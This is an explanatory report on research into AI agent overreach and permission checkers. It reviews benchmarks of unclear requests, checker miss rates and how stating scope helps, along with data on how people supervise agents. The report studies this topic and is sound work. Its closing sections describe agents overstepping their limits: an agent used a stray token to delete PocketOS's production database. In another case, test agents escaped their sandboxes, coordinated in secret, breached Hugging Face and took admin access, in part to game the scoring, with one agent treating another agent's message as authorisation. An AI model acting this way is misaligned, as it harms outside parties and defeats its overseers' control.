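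Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, though some participants may have welcomed it. For instance, most of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody's money or data was at risk. The difference between writing rules and approving each action was statistically significant, but the difference between writing rules and model review was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

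### Access that defences leave open

Tests of approval usually count only what an agent tried to do. If a checker would have allowed a payment to a stranger but the agent never proposed one, the test records no failure. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, looked for these gaps by asking each defence about actions that a task did not need. They used 97 office, banking and travel tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr's team broke several defences, and measured:

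leakage = harm weight of unneeded actions allowed ÷ harm weight of all unneeded actions offered

The weights run from 1 for a harmless read or draft to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Suppose the team tests a defence on two unneeded actions, checking a bank balance (weight 1) and paying a stranger (weight 27). The defence's leakage is 1 ÷ 28, or 0.04, if it allows only the balance check, and 27 ÷ 28, or 0.96, if it allows only the payment.

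Auto mode's leakage was 0.30, while four research defences scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Its leakage was only slightly lower than the 0.36 of a crude rule that lets the agent use any tool the task requires, on any account or file. But auto mode disrupted work less than most of the others, lowering the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 46 points for the most disruptive setup. Low leakage did not always mean fewer completed tasks. Progent, a defence that writes a list of permitted actions for each task and updates it as the work proceeds, had a leakage of 0.10 and no loss of completed tasks when it ran on Sonnet 5.

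Some of auto mode's leakage occurred because Anthropic built it to stop destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions in coding work, not to block every action a banking task doesn't need. Auto mode was also difficult to test because Sharma's team had to get the agent to propose each unneeded action. They did this by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request, but the agent did not always comply. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, as expected from a checker that treats the user's words as permission.

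### Harm that the command does not reveal

A permission checker can also fail because a harmful command looks harmless. Programmers often use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a file in the project determines what the command deletes, and that might include the source code. A checker that reads only the conversation and the command cannot tell whether the source code would be deleted.

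*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that reviews each command after running it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

The team compared Caper with auto mode and other approval systems on 682 coding tasks of varying risk, and on 102 tasks in which the damage was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

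| Approval method | 682 coding tasks | 102 tasks with hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Each task with hidden damage had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Caper blocked 1% of the twins. Without the report of what had changed, its reviewing model blocked 61.8% of them. Letting the model read the relevant files and predict the effects reduced harm as much as running the command did, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. This suggests that reading files may help a checker find hidden damage but still leave it blocking many safe commands. Cursor's reviewer also reads files before deciding, but Wu's team did not test it.

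Wu's team ran auto mode's checker on an OpenAI model and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the figures for auto mode do not describe the product that Anthropic's customers use. They also built the hidden-damage tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. A fairer comparison replaced auto mode's checker with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the general tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks.

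Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. Restoring a copy cannot recall a sent email or a leaked password, so the team cut off network access, which many real tasks need. An attacker could also write a script that detects the trial run and does nothing harmful until it is over, and neither set of tasks included such a script.

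## Experiments with unclear instructions

Caper gives a reviewer better information about what a command did, but no report of the change can show whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" meant to include a colleague's branches. Researchers study this problem by giving agents ordinary requests that leave out the action, the target or the permitted scope. These tests involve no attacker. Some measure what the agent does, and others measure whether a permission checker stops the agent.

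### UnderSpecBench

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, introduced UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of software operations work such as restarting a service or deleting stale branches. It has 69 task families, which the team drew from documented incidents, known software vulnerabilities and the documented behaviour of tools. Each family has one correct, safe action. The team wrote a fully explicit request for that action and produced 31 other wordings by swapping phrases, which makes 2,208 requests in all. The wordings vary in three ways:

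- **Intent (four levels).** The clearest wording states exactly what to do. Vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the agent is working on a live system.
- **Target (four levels).** The clearest wording gives the full name of one object. Vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects.
- **Blast radius (two levels).** The request concerns either a contained area or one that is shared or in live use.

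Combining these levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings. The files, the tools and the correct answer stay the same across all 32, so any change in the agent's behaviour comes from the wording or from chance.

After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state. The agent has crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object, or if it did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. Deleting the right branch with a command that also removes others would count.

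The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but according to the results section, this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Agents often stopped without acting, so the share of all runs that crossed a boundary was lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs in which it acted | Asked the user, share of all runs |
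|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The share of all runs that crossed a boundary estimates how often an unclear request ends in damage, while the share among runs in which the agent acted indicates how far to trust its actions. DeepSeek-v4 did as well as any other model when it acted, but it crossed boundaries in the most runs overall because it acted so often and hardly ever asked. Neither share predicts how often agents overstep in ordinary work, since only one wording in 32 is fully explicit.

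### Unclear targets and ignored danger

The next table compares the clearest wording with the vaguest, for runs in which the agent acted. Each row averages over the other two kinds of variation, so three-quarters of the requests with the clearest intent still had an unclear target. That explains why even these requests produced a safe result only half the time.

| What changed in the wording | Correct and safe | Wrong object | Too broad or destructive |
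|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius, small to large | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

An agent can often work out what a vague verb means. If a user says that a named stale branch needs attention, the agent can sensibly take that to mean deleting it. But if the user says to delete "the old one" and three branches fit, better reasoning would not reliably identify the right one, because nothing on the computer records which one the user meant. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and went ahead.

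A larger blast radius hardly slowed the agents. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned a contained area and 64.0% when it concerned a shared one. A careful person would slow down more, for a reason that a simple rule captures. Asking is worthwhile when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If answering a question takes the user one minute and the agent's guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking saves time on average when a mistake would take more than ten minutes to repair. The agent could reasonably guess about a private branch that takes five minutes to restore, but it should ask about a shared branch that would take a day to rebuild, even though it is equally uncertain in both cases. The agents in UnderSpecBench responded at least partly to uncertainty, but barely to how serious a mistake would be.

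Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means. A warning about shared systems signals danger without pointing to a missing fact, and vague intent also gives the agent little to ask about. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63% at the third level and 50% at the vaguest.

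The blast-radius result has some weaknesses. It compares only two levels. The wording changed between them but the environment did not, so an agent that looked around might have found nothing that seemed more dangerous at the higher level. The team also ran every agent with approval switched off, and none of the models was among the strongest available in mid-2026.

Whether agents went too far depended more on the kind of system than on warnings about it. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that changed one contained object, such as a project file or a build output. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure settings, where a small edit can affect everything that depends on the system. Ji's team therefore recommends keeping a person involved in that kind of work. In one of the incidents behind the benchmark, an agent working on a test environment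 deleted the production database of the company PocketOS.

Other tests have found that agents tend to guess. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 30 ambiguous tasks on a simulated desktop. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script to tidy a folder that held two scripts. Agents often chose one by name without reading either, and every file was lost. On average, the models showed an intention to act on a risky assumption in 74% of the ambiguous tasks and carried it out in 43%. Telling agents to consider the context, or to reflect before acting, lowered the rate across the whole benchmark but left a substantial risk. Those models are now old, but *SNARE* (2026) reports overreach in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model, although the tasks were designed to provoke it.

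### Missing rules in AM-Bench

Agents in UnderSpecBench could often see the alternatives they had to choose between, but a missing rule can be harder to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

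The researchers scored completion (whether the agent finished the work) separately from compliance (whether it obeyed the constraints in the complete version of the instructions), and success required both.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
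| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the constraints, agents finished about as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every run that finished broke a rule.

The score of zero is partly a result of the design. The team gave agents tools that could reach protected information, removed the instruction not to use them, and still scored each run against that instruction. An agent could pass only by guessing the rule, asking about it or happening to avoid those tools. The result is good evidence that agents do not supply missing rules for themselves, but little evidence of whether they would obey a rule they had been given. The complete version of the instructions, which included the rule, tested this, and compliance was almost perfect.

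Agents received no answer when they asked a question. Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The estimated compliance rate for missing constraints implies that agents asked in at most about one run in ten. An agent soon gets stuck without a goal, but it can finish the job without noticing that a rule is missing.

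### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent that asked about everything would avoid overreach in all these tests, but it would be useless. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a changed version that it should refuse or ask about. The two versions differ in only one detail of the request, the tools or the environment. For example, the changed version might leave out necessary information or include two records that contradict each other.

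An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have.

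Two agents can have similar overall scores but opposite faults. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% of pairs, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Opus carried out 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Opus would be the better choice where wrong actions do more harm than delays, and Gemini where delays do more harm. However, an agent can fail a task it should have carried out because it lacks the skill or is too cautious, and the test does not fully separate the two.

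AgentAbstain supports UnderSpecBench's finding about blast radius. The models tested declined or asked a question in 63% of tasks that would change something and 62% of tasks that only required a report. They also tended to notice problems too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Asking a question that late may not help if the agent has already done something irreversible. When a warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the sign in a tool's output.

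Some work on training agents to ask questions also measures both errors, asking needlessly and failing to ask when necessary. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before acting on 85.6% of vague requests. Across all requests, vague and clear, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary 84% of the time. Other methods that asked about as often varied considerably in how well they judged this. HiL-Bench penalises both needless questions and failures to consult a person, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks and varied how burdensome the agent believed a question to be, which is one of the two considerations in the rule for when to ask.

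The harness also affects how often a model asks the user for clarification. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji's team suspects that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they did not test this.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) found an even larger difference on 500 harmless tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that pauses to ask before continuing. Averaged over three models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%. The researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may have made OpenHands look better, but the comparison doesn't suggest that pausing to ask greatly reduced the work done.

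### Auto mode on AmPermBench

If the agent guesses instead of asking, a permission checker may still stop the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear stored files. It uses the same 4 × 4 × 2 design as UnderSpecBench and places permitted targets next to very similar forbidden ones.

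The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The team classified 142 of them as unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%. Anthropic's own figure was 17%, but it came from ordinary work by the company's staff, where forbidden targets seldom resemble permitted ones as closely as they did in this experiment.

Some of the misses occurred because the checker never saw the action. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The team had stored the lists of jobs and files there, and when the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it edited the list instead. Fifty-one of these edits were unsafe. The 81% therefore overstates the problem for companies that do not control real systems through files in a project folder, though some companies do.

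The checker also did poorly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions (30%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32%), so it showed no ability to tell them apart. Turning on auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Unlike the agents in UnderSpecBench, auto mode responded to higher stakes. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75% when the request concerned a production system or other shared resource. But its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%, so it had mostly become stricter about everything.

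These rates depend on labels from another model, Claude Opus, which judged whether each action was safe using the full conversation and a list of permitted targets. A person rechecked 50 of the actions and agreed with 44 of the labels. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, but the team did not recheck the other 203 actions.

The list of permitted targets raises a harder problem, because it can forbid actions that the request allows. Ji and colleagues describe the list as objective because it mechanically applies the limits in each request. But the broadest wordings drop the word "my" and ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets, while the list still permits only the user's own jobs. An agent that cancels a colleague's stale job could therefore be following the request but violating the list.

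### The scope-statement study

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues published *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, which measures how many misses come from limits that nobody stated. They tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (from the Chinese company Alibaba) on the 128 AmPermBench requests. They labelled each action by comparing its targets with the reference answers, without a model judge. An action was out of scope if any of its targets was not on the permitted list.

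| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked | Tasks that ended with an out-of-scope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 128 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 128 |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, so its high miss rate and low false-block rate both came from allowing nearly everything.

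The miss rates are not a fair comparison of the checkers, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions. Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions and Claude Code's proposed 24, so the difference in final damage came from the agents as well as the checkers. Yang and colleagues also set Codex to review commands that it would normally run in its sandbox without review. Claude Code's 54% miss rate is also imprecise, because its checker allowed 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions when the team resubmitted them on two other occasions.

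As in UnderSpecBench, naming the target made a large difference. When a request named the exact object, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When a request referred to a range of tickets without the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed out-of-scope actions for 31% of requests, and Codex did so for 75%.

**Stronger checkers.** The team sent the recorded actions to a more capable model from the same company, with nothing else changed. Codex's misses went from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the drop came from refusals rather than better judgement. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised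 actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The team next gave nine models the same checking procedure and added information about the targets, such as who owned each job. The average miss rate barely changed, from 58% with the usual information to 62% with tool outputs added and 59% with the current details of each target added as well. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague does not help a checker if it has no rule about colleagues' jobs.

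Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. The reference answers contained these rules, but the checkers had never received them.

Yang's team then added one sentence to each request to state its scope. For one cleanup task, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to a component called auth, but did not list those files. The checkers then judged the same actions again.

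| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper's abstract gives these miss rates for the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but the detailed results give them for all 143. The difference is small. Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter checker would normally block more legitimate work. When the scope was stated, a checker could use it to allow some actions as well as to block others.

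Extra information became useful once the checker had a rule to apply. In the test with nine models, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut it to 2%. The clearest case was cancelling a job by its number. The command contains only the number, so the checker needs earlier output to identify the job's owner. With the scope stated, the nine models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Neither Claude Code's checker nor Qwen Code's reads tool outputs.

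Codex had a different problem, as its checker approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. The checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible.

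Finally, each agent did all 128 tasks again with the scope stated. In these 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after its checker refused unrelated attempts to save notes. These improvements came from the agents, because the checkers had no out-of-scope actions to catch.

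Clarifying only part of a request helps much less. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three of the four AmPermBench task types and explained only which queue, environment or storage area each request meant. Agents still changed a wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything, depending on how the team arranged the checks. None did so when the request gave exact names. The agents had chosen the wrong objects before any check took place, and the checking model could not correct the choice because it could not see the environment.

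### Who is at fault when no rule forbids the action

These results suggest that some of the misses may not be mistakes. For example, a checker may not be wrong to let an agent delete a colleague's files if nobody told it they were off limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes this kind of overreach as "neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense". In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found that policies with explicit boundaries helped models detect more hazards and usually reduced false alarms. Beno concedes that a miss under a shorter policy "may be a defensible narrower reading", because the labels follow the longer policy.

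There is good reason to blame the request for the errors, because the same checkers made far fewer on the same actions after Yang's team added one sentence. But the team derived that sentence from the reference answers, so it named exactly the distinctions that mattered. A user who knows to limit a cleanup to one owner and one component has already noticed the danger. Most users would notice only some of it, and Yang's team did not test incomplete or mistaken statements. The closest evidence comes from *Intent Contracts*, where many errors remained after an incomplete clarification.

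The agent is often better placed to notice the problem than the user or a checker without tool outputs. It has listed the branches or jobs and can see that some belong to other people, which the user may have forgotten and the checker cannot see. If it finds a colleague's work among the matches, it can ask a specific question about it. This argument is strong for ownership, because the agent can see the evidence, but weaker for a rule that leaves no trace in the environment, as in some of the AM-Bench tasks. There, the agent would have to ask about a limit it had no reason to suspect.

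Most of the 132 decisions to allow were correct if, when the request doesn't cover an action, the checker should allow whatever the user has not forbidden. They were wrong if it should block whatever the user has not clearly authorised. Anthropic's instructions to its checker favour blocking, because they require the user to name the detail that makes an action dangerous. By that standard, Claude Code's checker arguably should have stopped the agent from deleting someone else's files. However, a stricter default would also have blocked a lot of authorised work, because the checkers could not tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones under the original wording. Codex's checker did fail when it approved 16 actions it had rated poorly authorised, because it had the rule and did not enforce it.

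The original miss rates still matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent work alone. If its staff write requests like those in AmPermBench, the colleague's files will be lost no matter who was at fault. A developer improving a checker learns more from the miss rates with the scope stated, because those rates show whether the checker applies a rule it has. Yang's team recommends that anyone who publishes a miss rate also report how they labelled the actions, what limits the requests contained, and what the checker could see.

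Stating the scope also changes what a test measures. Qu and colleagues ran 76 harmless tasks in Claude Code with and without a paragraph setting out what the user had agreed to. Removing the paragraph raised overreach from zero to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they also varied other features of the tasks, the first increase shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks. They warn that an agent given such a paragraph may match its actions to the text instead of working out sensible limits. The same caution applies to the 384 reruns, which show that agents follow a complete statement of scope, but not that they can fill in the parts a user leaves out.

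Yang's team suggests putting lasting limits in a standing policy, so that users do not have to write a new statement for every request. The team also suggests having the agent ask when the scope remains uncertain. A rule that an agent may delete only what its user created would protect the colleague's branch even if the user never thought about it. Under the same rule, an agent would have to ask before deleting the branches of someone who had left the company.

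## What deployed agents have been seen to do

Researchers decide how closely an agent is supervised in an experiment, but users decide in everyday use, and many loosen the controls as they gain experience. Companies' usage data show how people supervise agents, while incident reports describe cases where an agent did damage or overstepped its task.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, it measures how long each turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

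The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the rare, very long turns are more informative about unattended work. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

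Anthropic compares these times with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models could handle.

The two figures measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. Five hours is how long a person would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster. METR's tests also have no interruptions or real-world consequences. A 50% success rate is a poor reason to let an agent work alone. Rabanser's team wanted at least 99.9% for high-stakes unsupervised work, and the tasks a model completes that reliably are presumably much shorter.

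### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people switching from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

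Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting their settings. The data on approval also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged nearly five a day, and such heavy users may have preferred more autonomy from the start.

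Watching an agent is also a different safeguard from approving its actions. Someone watching can redirect an agent that has misunderstood a long task, but will seldom be quick enough to stop a single destructive command. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

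The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information such as test results (21%), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more when a request was unclear but hardly more when a mistake would be serious. The usage data cannot be used to tell whether the same is true in everyday work.

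Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### Prompts, plans and sessions without checks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

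The difference is weaker evidence than it looks. If 98% of an agent's proposed actions are acceptable, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach. The rejections suggest that people read plans, but the approvals could come from either careful or careless reviewing. The study in which 1,053 testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention.

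Many people had turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. For many users, the realistic alternative to a permission checker was therefore no review at all.

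### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These rates depend on how it chose and graded the sessions. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

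The two percentages count harm of severity 7 or above. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this was not an experiment. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two safeguards worked equally well.

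The preselection could also create a difference between the modes by itself. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 100 contained serious unrequested harm. Suppose also that the safety systems flagged 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and give the systems more to flag. Harm would appear in about 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. A different pattern of flagging could hide a real advantage for auto mode.

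Anthropic also doesn't explain how its grading model treated approvals. Under manual approval, a person has usually clicked to allow the harmful action before it runs. If the model counted that click as an explicit request, it would find less unrequested harm in those sessions than if it looked only at the original instructions. Anthropic gives no figure for bypass mode either, so readers can't tell how much either safeguard helps compared with having none.

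The tester study avoids the first two problems because the testers and the checker judged the same commands. Both studies favour auto mode and they have different weaknesses, so the result is more credible than it would be from the flagged sessions alone.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent had been given a task only in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. When its credentials did not work, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding live data.

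Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that after the agent deleted the database, the hosting company's system wiped the backups too. PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames that company, Railway, as well as the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours.

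The accounts mention no safeguard that intervened, and PocketOS apparently learned of the deletion from the damage. A user watching the screen would have had nine seconds to react. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company had not realised the token allowed such access. A narrower token would have protected the data however the agent behaved, and separate backups would have limited the loss. The Verge adds that the company eventually recovered its data, and cautions that some details come from the agent's own explanation.

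None of these accounts mentions an earlier test that covered this failure. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 prompt injections in a test in a restricted coding environment, but the failure at PocketOS happened without an attack.

Anthropic describes similar cases among its own staff in which auto mode blocked the action. One person asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another session, an agent tried to stop a huge number of processes on a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The checker prevented serious damage in these cases, but Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and readers can't learn from them about the actions that the checker wrongly allowed.

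### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused a much larger incident in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must exploit a flaw in a supplied program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI authorised the agents to attack those programs inside sandboxes, without open internet access or contact between agents.

The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files to each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A technical report by OpenAI states that the agents obtained production credentials, limited internal data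 and four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. METR concludes that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

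Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no authorisation, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead, treating that message as if it were permission from the people running the test.

People noticed parts of this activity several times before anyone stopped it:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
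|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July response did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
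| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the breach |

Hugging Face had therefore detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then.

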